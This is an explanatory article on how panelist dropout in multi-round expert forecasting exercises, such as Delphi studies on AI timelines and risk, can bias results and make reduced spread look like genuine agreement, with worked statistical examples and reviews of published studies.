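# Panelist attrition in multi-round AI forecasting exercises

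## Multi-round expert panels and the ways people leave them

Panelist attrition, or dropout, is the loss of people from a panel after they have joined it. It affects any study that questions the same group more than once, including the expert panels behind many published estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it might be. These panels run for weeks, months or sometimes years, and along the way panelists get busy, change jobs or decide that the exercise is a waste of time. The final figures come from whoever remains. If the people who left would have answered differently, those figures contain an error that researchers call attrition bias.

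### Why ask the same people again?

Forecasts about AI become outdated quickly. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three years earlier, superforecasters (generalists selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that was open from April 20 to May 11. The median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A new model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

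A series of separate surveys would show some of this movement, but not which people had changed their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites two surveys of AI researchers in which the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047. It leaves open whether the researchers were responding to evidence or just following an old habit of predicting that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away. Questioning the same people twice at least lets the organizers compare each person's answers.

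*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a domain where feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Because organizers cannot wait until 2100 to learn whose estimate was best, they often have panelists exchange reasons and revise their estimates instead. If dropout skews the panel's figure, no outcome will arrive in time to reveal the error.

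### Three formats, and what silence means in each

The oldest format is the Delphi study, which researchers at RAND, an American research organization, developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the classical procedure. It often starts with a Round 0, in which panelists suggest in their own words which issues the study should cover. In Round 1, each panelist answers a fixed list of questions alone and explains the answers. The organizers then send each panelist an anonymous summary of the group's typical answer, the spread around it and the main arguments, along with the panelist's own earlier answers. In Round 2, panelists keep or change their answers. The cycle repeats until the group agrees, the answers stop changing, or the panel completes a preset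 number of rounds, which is the stopping rule the manual recommends.

Most Delphi studies stop after two or three rounds. A round usually stays open for one to eight weeks, and preparing the feedback can take another three to six. Three four-week rounds with two four-week gaps take 20 weeks, a long time to hold a busy AI researcher's attention. Khodyakov and colleagues write that losing half the panel or more is not rare.

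Because a Delphi round repeats the previous round's questions, a panelist who doesn't respond in Round 2 has usually left an answer on file. The panelist may still stand by that answer, but may equally have changed position and not bothered to say so, or never seen the email. Organizers who carry the old answer forward are assuming that the panelist still stands by it.

A newer variant, the real-time Delphi, has no rounds. Panelists log in when they like, see a running summary and change their answers as often as they want. Khodyakov and colleagues report that this may reduce attrition. The format also makes attrition harder to define because, unless the platform records visits, someone who answered once and left for good looks the same as someone who was content with their first answer.

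Participants in a multi-stage forecasting tournament compete for rewards. They typically forecast alone, then compare reasons with a team, then consider arguments from people outside that team, and submit final forecasts before a closing date. Organizers score the short-range questions once the outcomes are known. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions to 169 people in four stages over four months. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the tournament also encouraged participants to write rationales that improved other people's forecasts.

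A tournament forecast normally stands until the participant changes it. If a participant quits after the first stage, their forecast can therefore look like a settled view even though they never saw any counterarguments to it. Organizers decide whether to include such forecasts in the final median, and their decision can make a large difference.

The third format is the standing panel, which answers one survey, or wave, after another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly version with five or six forecasting questions per wave, planned to run for at least three years. Most questions are new each time and nobody has to revisit an old answer, so a panelist who misses the wave on robotics has no earlier robotics forecast to fill the gap. Missed waves also matter when the organizers repeat a question, because only people who answered both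 times can show a change of mind. When the panel first repeated a question, nine months after the original, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both waves.

### Ways of leaving

Some people leave a panel before they have forecast anything. Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, in *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, call a failure to recruit someone "nonresponse" and use "attrition" only for losses after a person has enrolled and taken part. People who accept an invitation to an expert panel but never submit a forecast fall between the two categories. They have no first-round answer, so most before-and-after comparisons leave them out without reporting it. Early losses can still skew a panel. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of the experts targeted by Murphy and colleagues but only 8% of the first wave's respondents.

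Multi-round panels usually lose people between rounds. Panelists who answered the first round but not the last are leavers, and those who answered the last are completers. Wagner and colleagues, writing about aging studies, trace such losses to three failures: the team can't locate the person, can locate but not reach them, or reaches them and gets a refusal. In aging studies, people move into nursing homes. The equivalent for an AI panel is probably a researcher who leaves a university for a company and stops reading the old inbox. Organizers would find it hard to tell a dead address from an ignored email.

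Others skip a round and come back. Wagner and colleagues note that it is hard to tell at the time whether an absence is temporary, and that studies apply different rules, such as counting a person as gone after a set number of missed waves. In economic forecasting, more than 130 forecasters have taken part in the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters since it began, but Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, found that more than half do not participate regularly. Many are absent for long stretches and then return. The membership is least stable in periods of economic stress, when people most want to know what forecasters think. AI panels could easily have the same problem in a month of major model releases, when the experts are busiest.

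Panelists can also complete a round but leave individual questions blank. Khodyakov and colleagues say people tend to skip questions they find unclear or repetitive, or feel unqualified to answer. They would rather have panelists give a best guess than tick "I do not know." On a questionnaire that runs from chip supply to bioweapons, a question may get only 25 answers from 60 returned forms. The manual advises organizers who allow skipping and do not fill in missing answers to report the number of answers for every question.

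Finally, some people stop trying but stay, and the retention rate still counts them as present. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), a study of state transportation department employees trying out AI tools, had 133 people who responded in both waves. The researchers removed everyone who gave the same rating to all 16 items in either wave, which left 124. That screen works for rating scales but is much less useful in a Delphi study, where a panelist who resubmits last round's probabilities may have thought hard and found no reason to change them. Khodyakov and colleagues also warn that dissenters may shift toward the group just to finish the exercise.

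### Retention rates and their denominators

In a hypothetical panel, 100 people answer the first round, 80 of them answer the second, and 64 of those answer the third. Round-to-round retention is 80% both times. Cumulative retention, the share of first-round panelists who also answered the last round, is 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. Two more rounds at the same rate would lower it to 41%, though each round's retention would still look high if reported separately.

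Suppose also that the organizers invited 200 people and 125 accepted. The same 64 final answers then support four different percentages:

| Denominator | People | Share answering the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 200 | 32% |
| Accepted | 125 | 51% |
| Answered the first round | 100 | 64% |
| Answered the second round | 80 | 80% |

None of these is wrong, but a reader who sees "80% participation" without the denominator will probably picture a much more complete panel than actually exists. The gap can be wide in large opinion panels. For one survey, the Pew Research Center (2023) reported that 8,842 of 9,577 sampled panelists responded, a rate of 92%, but the cumulative rate was 3% once everyone who had declined to join or had since left was counted. NORC, a survey organization that promotes its own panel, complains that some competitors invite only their 3,000 active members and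 ignore the 7,000 who have left.

Calculating retention from head counts also overstates it when newcomers join a later round. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) had 158 eligible participants in its first survey and 101 in its second. Dividing 101 by 158 gives 64%, but six of the 101 were not in the first eligible sample. The other 95 were in both, so retention was 60%.

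### Why is the answer missing?

The harm from losing panelists depends more on why they leave than on how many leave. Statisticians sort missing answers into three classes, following Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s.

The mildest class of missing data is "missing completely at random", where a panelist's absence has nothing to do with anyone's answer. For example, a server fault might delete the invitations to a randomly chosen tenth of an AI panel. The organizers would lose precision because they have fewer forecasts, but the loss wouldn't bias the remaining ones.

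The next class covers absences that recorded facts explain, misleadingly called "missing at random." Lab employees might leave a panel twice as often as academics and also expect faster progress. The raw result then shifts toward the academics' slower forecasts. But if, within each profession, leavers would have answered like completers, the organizers can correct this by giving the remaining lab employees more weight. First-round forecasts are recorded facts too. If people who began with very high risk estimates leave more often, the organizers can adjust for that, provided that the leavers would have later answered like completers who started with similar estimates.

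*From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) is a small interview study of attitudes to AI in museums. Its panel shrank from 23 people to 19 between 2023 and 2026, losing both of its collection researchers, one of whom had been among the strongest resisters of AI. The study acknowledges that their departure may have contributed to the apparent softening of attitudes. The authors could spot this pattern because they had recorded panelists' occupations, but they could not correct for it by reweighting because no collection researchers remained.

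In the worst class, "missing not at random", whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for every recorded fact. For example, a researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% in Round 1, but over the next two months comes to think it is closer to 50%. She opens the feedback, sees a group median of 3%, concludes that the panel isn't serious and drops out. The organizers have only her background and her Round 1 forecast, so to them she looks like a typical moderate who got busy.

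The organizers' records can't show whether the leavers' final estimates would have differed from the completers'. In the panel of 100, suppose the 64 completers end with an average estimate of 10%, and the 36 leavers had first-round answers and professions much like everyone else's. If the leavers would also have averaged 10% in the last round, the full-panel average would be 10%. If they would have averaged 40%, it would be 0.64 × 10% + 0.36 × 40% = 20.8%. The organizers hold the same data in both cases, so any statistical test on that data must return the same result.

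The usual check for attrition bias can miss differences in opinion between the people who stay and the people who leave. The coding-assistant study compared the two groups on gender, experience, role, programming language, company size and country. It found no significant differences and reported this as a sign that attrition was not systematic. That is some evidence against uneven losses on those six traits, although a comparison of 158 people could miss a moderate imbalance. But the comparison did not include opinions about AI. Engineers who had come to dislike their coding assistants and stopped answering surveys about them could have matched the rest on all six traits.

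The transportation study made a more informative comparison, between the first-wave attitudes of people who finished and those of people who didn't. But even that comparison only covers answers people gave before they left. To learn anything about how they would have answered the next round, the organizers have to get some of them to respond, or make assumptions about them and state those assumptions.

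## How dropout can look like agreement

Organizers of Delphi studies expect answers to converge. In most of RAND's early exercises, a wide spread of first-round answers shrank steadily over the later rounds, as Dalkey reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968). The spread can shrink because panelists weigh each other's arguments and move closer, as readers usually assume, or because people with unusual answers stop answering. A table of medians and ranges can look the same in both cases. Apparent convergence means any fall in the spread of reported answers, whatever caused it.

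### Splitting the change in two

A report on a multi-round study might give the spread of everyone's first-round answers and the spread of the completers' last-round answers. To tell persuasion from dropout, readers also need the spread of the completers' first-round answers. Organizers can calculate this from data they already hold if they can link each person's answers across rounds.

Let V stand for the variance. To calculate it, take each answer's distance from the mean, square it, add up the squares and divide by one less than the number of answers. (Its square root is the standard deviation.) Adding and subtracting the extra number gives:

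V_last(completers) − V_first(everyone) = [V_last(completers) − V_first(completers)] + [V_first(completers) − V_first(everyone)]

The first bracket, the revision effect, compares the same people at two times, so it is zero unless somebody changed an answer. The second, the composition effect, compares two groups of people at one time and would be just as large if nobody had changed an answer. The equation is just arithmetic, so it works for an interquartile range, a mean or a percentage of votes.

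Suppose ten experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%. The two with the highest estimates drop out before the last round. The table shows what happens if the other eight resubmit their old answers, and if one of them moves from 5% to 25%. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, with the quartiles taken as the medians of the lower and upper halves.

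| | All ten, first round | Eight completers, nobody revises | Eight completers, one moves from 5% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.8% | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| Median | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Interquartile range | 18 points | 5.5 points | 13 points |
| Variance | 397.5 | 40.0 | 84.3 |

Even if nobody revises, the mean falls by more than half and the variance by 90%. The revision effect is zero and the composition effect is −357.5. The median hardly moves, which makes it a better headline figure, but reporting it doesn't stop dropout from looking like agreement. A report could truthfully state that the middle half of the forecasts narrowed from 18 points to 5.5, and most readers would conclude that the experts had persuaded each other.

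In the last column, one of the eight completers has become much more worried, and the variance among them has more than doubled, from 40.0 to 84.3, a revision effect of +44.3. The composition effect is still −357.5, so the reported variance falls by 313.2 and the panel appears to converge, even though its remaining members have moved apart.

The composition effect describes first-round answers, so it doesn't measure attrition bias, which depends on what the leavers would have answered in the last round. If the eight completers kept their answers and the two leavers would have lowered theirs to 10% each after reading the feedback, the full panel's final variance would have been 34.0. That is close to the reported 40.0, despite the large composition effect. If the leavers would instead have kept their answers of 40% and 60%, the full panel's final variance would have been 397.5.

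Attrition can also bias a study when the composition effect is small. The researcher in the earlier example quit after her estimate had privately risen from 5% to 50%, but her departure would barely change the composition effect because her recorded answer was ordinary. If the composition effect is large, however, much of the reported narrowing happened without the completers changing their minds.

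### Votes and thresholds

Some panels vote on statements instead of giving numbers, and the organizers declare consensus when a set share agrees. Suppose that share is 75%. In the first round, 13 of 20 panelists (65%) agree with a statement, so it fails. Then four dissenters and one supporter leave. Nobody who stays changes their vote, but 12 of the remaining 15 (80%) now agree, so the statement passes. To reach 75% in the full panel, the supporters would have had to persuade two of the seven dissenters.

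The statement passes only if at least four of the five panelists who leave are dissenters. That is true of 476 of the 15,504 possible groups of five, so random dropout would produce a false consensus about 3% of the time. On a questionnaire with 30 statements that all start at 65% agreement, about one would pass this way on average. If organizers retire a statement once it passes, the panel cannot correct the mistake in later rounds.

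The same thing happened with real people in a small study. In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007) asked 12 health students for their views on eight statements about teamwork over three rounds. Two students missed Round 2 but came back for Round 3. Agreement with one statement went from 58% (7 of 12) to 70% (7 of 10) and then back to 59% (7 of 12), and both returning students disagreed with it. The 58% and 59% differ only through rounding in the published table. If the study had stopped after Round 2 and counted 70% agreement as consensus, it would have recorded a consensus that depended on two absences. The researchers say that the missing responses gave a misleading impression of agreement.

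The researchers sometimes reworded statements between rounds, so it isn't certain that the two students would have rejected the Round 2 version. The students also ranked the statements by importance, and the standard deviation of the ranks for the same statement fell from 2.27 in Round 1 to 1.08 in Round 3. All 12 students answered both times, so dropout can't explain that fall.

Most participants who leave don't come back, which makes the published totals hard to interpret. *A new trial monitoring plan (TMP) template for clinical trials* describes a two-round Delphi study in which the number of items that more than 70% of participants rated as critical rose from 22 of 66 to 37 of 72. Between the rounds, 7 of the 47 participants left, 3 newcomers joined and the list of items grew. Some of the increase surely came from people changing their ratings. To find out how much, one would have to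 compare the ratings that the remaining participants gave the original items in each round.

Waiting until answers stop changing, a common alternative to a consensus rule, has the same problem. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed such a test in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975). They counted how many people gave each answer in two successive rounds, added up the differences, halved the total and divided by the number of participants. They treated anything under 15% as background noise. In the voting example, supporters fall by one and dissenters by four, so the result is 5 ÷ 2 ÷ 20, or 12.5%. The panel's opinion would count as stable even though it has lost more than half of its dissenters. Organizers shouldn't apply the test to a shrinking panel, because it was designed for a fixed group of participants.

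### The pattern of leaving

The same rate of loss can make a panel look more united, more divided or neither. Take a large panel whose views follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, and remove 20% of it in different ways:

| Who leaves | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | No expected change | No expected change | No expected change |
| The 10% at each end | Falls 34% | Falls 22% | No change |
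| The highest 20% | Falls 24% | Falls 19% | Falls by 0.35 of the original standard deviation |
| The middle 20% | Rises 12% | Rises 25% | No change |

The effect of dropout is probably hardest to notice when panelists leave equally from the high and low ends of the forecasts. The standard deviation drops by a third, but the mean stays the same, so a reader who checks whether the forecast has moved will find nothing odd. Losing panelists from only one end shrinks the spread less but also shifts the forecast.

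Panelists with middling forecasts may leave too, perhaps because they have no strong opinion and find the exercise dull. Their departure makes the panel look more polarized than it was. This could offset any narrowing of the spread caused by persuasion among the completers, so an unchanged spread doesn't prove that dropout was harmless.

These cases are extreme because they assume that every outlier quits and every moderate stays. Suppose instead that 40% of the people in the top and bottom tenths leave, against 15% of everyone else. The overall loss is still 20%, but the standard deviation falls by only about 7%, even though outliers are more than twice as likely to leave. Someone who sees a panel's standard deviation halve after a 20% loss should not assume that dropout caused it, at least if the first-round answers were roughly normal.

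Forecasts of catastrophe are usually skewed. In the ten-person example, most answers are near the bottom and a few are much higher. The two highest forecasts account for three-quarters of the total squared distance from the mean. Losing those two forecasters cut the standard deviation by 68%, compared with 24% in the table, so dropout among the most worried panelists looks like agreement. If the two lowest forecasters had left instead, the standard deviation would have risen slightly, from 19.9 to 21.2 points, which would look like mild disagreement.

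How much the panel appears to have converged also depends on the scale, so two analysts could reach very different conclusions from the same ten people. Some analysts take logarithms of small probabilities, so that the gap between 1% and 10% counts as much as the gap between 10% and 100%. On that scale, losing the two highest forecasts cuts the standard deviation by 29%.

Even random dropout can look like agreement in a small panel. "No expected change" describes the average over many possible losses, but only one of them happens in any given study. If two of the ten forecasters leave at random, there is a one in five chance that the person at 60% is among them, and whenever that happens the variance falls by more than half.

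It takes data from real panels to determine whether dissenters drop out more often than other panelists. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011) warn in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* that they may, and that studies would then overstate consensus.

### When the thinned panel becomes the feedback

In a study with three or more rounds, panelists who leave can affect the people who stay as well as the statistics, because each round's answers become the next round's feedback. The summary of Round 1 includes everyone who answered it. If the two highest forecasters then skip Round 2, and the organizers summarize only the answers they received, the remaining eight go into Round 3 with a summary that leaves those two out.

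The expert who said 20% was at the upper edge of the middle half of answers in the Round 1 summary, which ran from 2% to 20%, and two people were above her. In the Round 2 summary, the middle half runs from 2% to 7.5%. Her forecast is now the highest in the study and twice the next highest. She may well wonder what everyone else knows, even though no new argument has appeared.

Suppose she comes down to 10%. The variance drops from 40.0 to 12.5 and the mean from 6.0% to 4.75%. The decomposition correctly counts this as revision, since a completer changed her answer, but dropout prompted the change. The composition effect can therefore understate the total damage from dropout, and comparing completers with themselves does not remove the part that comes through revision.

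There is decent evidence that panelists whose answers are far from the group's tend to change them. In another chapter of Linstone and Turoff, Mulgrave and Ducanis describe a three-round exercise with 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers. They compared the most and least dogmatic members of the class, as measured by a personality test. In Round 2, roughly half to three-quarters of those whose answers lay outside the middle half of the group's changed them, depending on the type of question, compared with fewer than a third of those inside it. The dogmatic students changed their answers more often than the others, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that dogmatic people look for an authority and that the group median was the only one available.

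Outliers might move because they realize they are wrong, so a tendency to move doesn't show that a misleading summary would move them. Experiments with false feedback are a better test. Scheibe and colleagues had 21 members of a transportation-planning class rate the importance of nine goals. After the first round, the researchers secretly altered the results for one goal, which was to keep construction and operating costs down. Several students shifted toward the false average. The next summary showed the group's real answers, and by the following round most of the shift had disappeared, though the ratings stayed slightly lower from then on.

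Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, found a more persistent effect among panelists who had more than enough mathematical background for their task, estimating the areas of irregular shapes. He gave them deceptive figures as the group's response, and most of them moved toward those figures. This effect grew stronger with repetition, and the panelists mostly became more confident in their answers over the rounds.

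A summary of a thinned panel correctly reports the answers that came in, so it isn't false in the way these were. But its effect could resemble Tolon's result more than the transportation one, because the people who dropped out don't return. In the transportation class, the real distribution came back in the next round and undid most of the error. After dropout, each new summary leaves out the same opinions, and it may also include answers that the previous summary pulled toward the center. None of the experiments tested dropout itself, so this likely mechanism is an inference.

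Dropout could also affect how the remaining panelists revise their answers. In *The impact of panel composition and topic on stakeholder perspectives*, Khodyakov, Park and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned patients and health professionals either to a panel of their own group or to a mixed one, and asked them to rate how serious various pregnancy-related outcomes were. Patients changed 59% of their answers in the mixed panel and 50% among other patients, while professionals changed 53% in the mixed panel and 58% among other professionals. The overall differences were too uncertain to rely on, although the effect on patients was clearer for outcomes of low and medium severity. If something similar holds for AI panels, losing most of the lab employees would remove their forecasts and also change how the academics respond to the discussion.

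Panel size might play a part too. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports a forecasting experiment in which people were least likely to change their opinions in medium-sized groups, though group size made no difference to how much their forecasts improved. Losing panelists could therefore make those who remain either more or less willing to revise, depending on the panel's starting size.

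The risk depends on the format. In a two-round Delphi study, the only feedback comes from Round 1, so later dropout can't distort it. A real-time platform that keeps old answers in its running summary prevents extreme forecasts from suddenly disappearing when panelists leave, but it may show positions that nobody still holds. When someone quits a tournament, their forecast can stay on display with no one defending the arguments behind it, and the other participants may reasonably take less notice of it.

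### How much do panelists really revise?

Panelists do change their answers, often a lot, so the effects of dropout don't mean that convergence is usually fake. In *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov and Chen studied 55 people in two online panels who rated the same items before and after feedback and discussion. They only used questions that a person had answered twice, so every change they counted was a revision by the same person. Panelists changed their answers in 47% of the 1,846 pairs, moving toward the group median in 28% of all pairs and away from it in 19%.

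About 60% of the changes were toward the group median. If people were answering afresh with the same amount of random error each time, they would be as likely to land farther from the median as closer to it. A 60–40 split suggests a real pull toward the middle, but not an overwhelming one. The counts also leave out how far each answer moved. A few large moves outward could outweigh many small ones inward, so an organizer still has to calculate the completers' spread in both rounds. How actively people took part in the discussion predicted whether they changed their answers, and in which direction.

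The three panels of patients and professionals had a similar overall rate. Participants changed 55% of the 1,491 answers they gave twice, and they changed 38% by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* reports a much lower rate. Seven people valued states of health before and after discussing them, and they changed 16 of 441 responses, or 3.6%. Because these rates differ so much, an organizer can't take a typical amount of revision from the literature, subtract it from the observed convergence and attribute the rest to dropout.

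Answers can also converge on most items even when panelists revise little. In *Strategies to enhance risk communication about medicines in Malaysia*, a two-round study, the standard deviation fell for 21 of the 23 strategies that appeared in both rounds. Yet for 31 of 39 panelists the median change across items was zero, and no panelist's median change exceeded one point. A few outliers moving inward on each item could produce this pattern without any dropout, but dropout could also produce it.

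People give mixed reasons for revising. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, studied three surveys in which patients and health professionals chose outcomes for cancer trials to measure. Among the 2,068 typed explanations that the researchers could classify, the most common reason was having had time to reflect (23%). Another 21% involved trying to see the matter from someone else's point of view, and about two-thirds of those, or roughly one in seven of all the classified explanations, mentioned other participants' scores. The scores may have influenced more revisions than this, since people don't always know why they changed their minds and may not want to admit that they followed the group.

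Some revisions improve accuracy. In *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970), groups answered general knowledge questions and then revised their answers. When the feedback included a relevant fact along with the group's median and quartiles, people changed more answers and became more accurate. Other revisions may come from politeness or fatigue. In the transportation class, the students who conformed most were less satisfied with the process, and Scheibe and colleagues worried that anonymity had let people "capitulate, but only on paper." A panelist who finishes every round but capitulates in this way adds to the revision effect just as a convinced one would. The decomposition can show that panelists changed their answers, but finding out whether they changed their minds requires written reasons or a follow-up question.

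The cancer surveys also show how hard it is to separate the two effects from published totals, even when revision is common. Among people who finished both rounds, 97%, 84% and 92% changed at least one score. The number of outcomes that reached consensus rose in every survey, and Fish and colleagues attribute this to the changed scores. But the panels were shrinking at the same time:

| Survey | First-round participants | Second-round participants | Loss | Outcomes reaching consensus |
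|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anal cancer | 182 | 147 | 19% | 12, then 14 |
| Gastric cancer | 952 | 662 | 30% | 11, then 13 |
| Prostate cancer | 174 | 158 | 9% | 9, then 13 |

One of the 14 outcomes in the anal cancer survey was new in the second round, so the gain among the original outcomes was only one. The survey with the lowest dropout gained the most, which counts against dropout as the main cause, but three surveys are too few to settle it. A better check would be to take the first-round scores of only the 147, 662 and 158 people who finished, and count how many outcomes already met the consensus rule. If those counts were 12, 11 and 9, changed scores would account for the whole increase.

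## Do people who leave Delphi studies think differently?

Dropout is most likely to produce false agreement when dissenters quit more often than other panelists. Writers on the Delphi method often suggest or state that dissenters do, but supporting data are hard to find.

In 2011 Sinha and colleagues wrote that people with minority opinions "may be more likely to drop out". They cite no study in that sentence, and the 15 Delphi studies they were reviewing couldn't have shown whether it was true, because only 11 reported what share of first-round respondents finished and none gave the results for every item in every round. A 2025 review, *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, quotes the same suspicion from Gargon and colleagues and notes that the studies it covers rarely discuss why people left. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales* (2021), Belton, Wright and colleagues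 write, without the "may", that dissenters are more likely to leave where attrition is high, and cite a 2019 article by Humphrey-Murto and de Wit. Anyone tracing the claim further back could start with Bardecki's 1984 study of participants' attitudes to the Delphi method.

Dissenters may be more likely to drop out of a Delphi study, since ignoring the next email is less work than defending an unpopular position in writing. It is equally plausible that they are more likely to stay, because they might persuade the others, while panelists with views near the middle can skip a round knowing that the result will be much the same without them.

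### How to compare leavers with completers

People who leave a Delphi study have no last-round answers, so researchers compare the first-round answers of those who continued and those who didn't, using a plot, a significance test or both. In a three-round study, they can do the same with the second-round answers of people who left before the third. This later comparison is more interesting because those people had already seen how far their answers were from the group's.

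Some study designs make it impossible to compare the early ratings of people who leave with those of people who stay. In *Beyond the canvas*, Aboud, AlAli and colleagues (2026) asked 120 Saudi art experts how to recognize artistically gifted students. The experts gave ideas in their own words in the first round and began giving ratings in the second. Nine people left between the two rounds, so they never rated anything.

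Where ratings exist, researchers should compare leavers with completers in the same profession or stakeholder group. Suppose an AI panel has 50 lab employees who average 30% on some question and 50 academics who average 10%. Then 25 lab employees and 10 academics leave, and within each profession the leavers' average was the same as the completers'. When the professions are pooled, the 35 leavers average 24% and the 65 completers 18%, only because lab employees make up a larger share of the leavers.

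Pooling the professions can also hide a real difference between leavers and completers. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of lab employees and academics, and half of each group leaves. Among the lab employees, leavers averaged 35% and completers 25%. Among the academics, leavers averaged 5% and completers 15%. Leavers and completers then both average 20% overall, even though the people with more extreme views left in each profession.

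Comparing averages has a more basic weakness as a test of the minority-dropout claim, which is about how far panelists are from the group. Dissenters on opposite sides can cancel out in an average. Say six panelists rate an item 1, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9 on a nine-point scale, and the two who gave 1 and 9 leave. Leavers and completers both average 5, so a test of averages finds no difference. But the leavers' ratings are on average 4 points from the group median, compared with half a point for the completers. A researcher who wants to know whether dissenters leave should compare those distances.

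Averages work better on lopsided items. If nearly everyone rates an item 8 or 9, all the dissenters are below them, so if the dissenters left, the leavers would have a lower average. Researchers also shouldn't average each person's ratings over many items before comparing, because disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out. A panelist who rates a popular item 1 and an unpopular item 9 disagrees with the group twice but has an ordinary average of 5.

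### Three studies that checked

The largest of the three comes from clinical trials. Whitham, Turzanski and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a standardised set of metrics for monitoring site performance*, asked people who run British trials which measures of a hospital's performance are critical to track. Of the 277 people who completed the first round, 251 completed the second and 211 the third. The researchers compared the 26 who left after the first round with the 251 who continued, using each item's average first-round score and the percentage who had called it critical. They made the same comparison between the 40 who left after the second round and the 211 who finished. They found no evidence of attrition bias at either point.

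Whitham and colleagues analyzed all panelists together, so their comparison doesn't show whether leavers differed from completers in the same job. They describe the losses as reasonably proportionate across jobs, which seems generous, since 18 of the 44 trial coordinators left (41%), about twice the rate among everyone else (21%).

Their published scores for all three rounds cover only the 211 people who finished, which provides the check that the cancer surveys lacked. A measure reached consensus if at least 70% of respondents rated it critical and fewer than 15% rated it unimportant. Among those 211 people, 6 of the original 28 measures reached consensus in the first round and 13 in the third. Nobody joined or left that group, so the increase came from people changing their scores. Dropout could have influenced it only indirectly, through the feedback.

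Bruns, Benjamin and colleagues (2021), in *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs*, asked experts to judge standards for treating young people with serious emotional disorders at home. In the first round, 74 people rated the standards for practitioners, but only 38 of them completed the second round. The people who stayed and the people who left did not differ significantly in their first-round ratings, or in their roles, years of experience or any other characteristic that the researchers measured.

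More than 90% of this panel's first-round respondents rated each standard essential or optional rather than inadvisable, so there were few dissenters on substance who could drop out. Respondents disagreed more about the wording, with approval as low as 51% for one standard, so leavers and completers could have differed more on that.

In *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* (STROPS), Chaplin, Kirkham and colleagues (2020) compared leavers with completers within each stakeholder group. STROPS is a guideline for reporting studies of how genes affect people's responses to drugs. Seventy-one people scored 92 items in the first round, and 52 returned for the second. The researchers calculated each person's average first-round score, then visually compared boxplots of these averages for leavers and completers in each group. The distributions seemed similar, and the researchers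 concluded that there was no evidence of attrition bias.

The people who left were ten primary researchers, five journal editors and four systematic reviewers. A boxplot of four people gives little information. Each person's score was also an average over 92 items, so the plots compare how generously people rated items overall, which has little to do with whether they disagreed with their colleagues.

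### What a null result can rule out

A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. The table shows how many standard deviations apart the average answers of leavers and stayers would have to be for an ordinary t-test at the 5% level to have 80% power. Chaplin and colleagues ran no such test, so their rows show what one could have detected with their numbers of leavers and stayers.

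| Comparison | Stayed | Left | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitham and colleagues, after Round 1 | 251 | 26 | 0.58 |
| Whitham and colleagues, after Round 2 | 211 | 40 | 0.48 |
| Bruns and colleagues, practitioner standards | 38 | 36 | 0.66 |
| Chaplin and colleagues, primary researchers | 31 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Chaplin and colleagues, journal editors | 10 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Chaplin and colleagues, systematic reviewers | 11 | 4 | 1.8 |

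The detectable difference of 0.66 standard deviations for Bruns and colleagues is optimistic because it does not account for their Bonferroni correction. They tested many standards, and the correction requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. At their reported threshold of p < 0.001, the detectable difference rises to about one standard deviation. The correction protects against false alarms, but someone checking for attrition bias should probably worry more about missing a real problem.

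Two-thirds of a standard deviation is a lot. Take an AI panel of the same size, with 38 completers and 36 leavers, whose first-round estimates of some risk have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the leavers had averaged 13 points more than the completers, the test would still miss the difference about one time in five. Meanwhile the completers' first-round average would be about 6 points below the full panel's, so a panel that started at 16% would look as if it had started at 10%. (The skew in estimates of catastrophe makes a t-test on the raw percentages less trustworthy still.)

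Counting dissenters directly has the same problem. Suppose 15 of the 74 people reject a statement and the other 59 accept it, and 10 of the 15 leave, compared with 26 of the 59. Dissenters then leave at one and a half times the rate of the others, and agreement on the panel rises from 80% to 87% without anyone changing their mind. Yet a chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.12, which researchers would report as "no significant difference."

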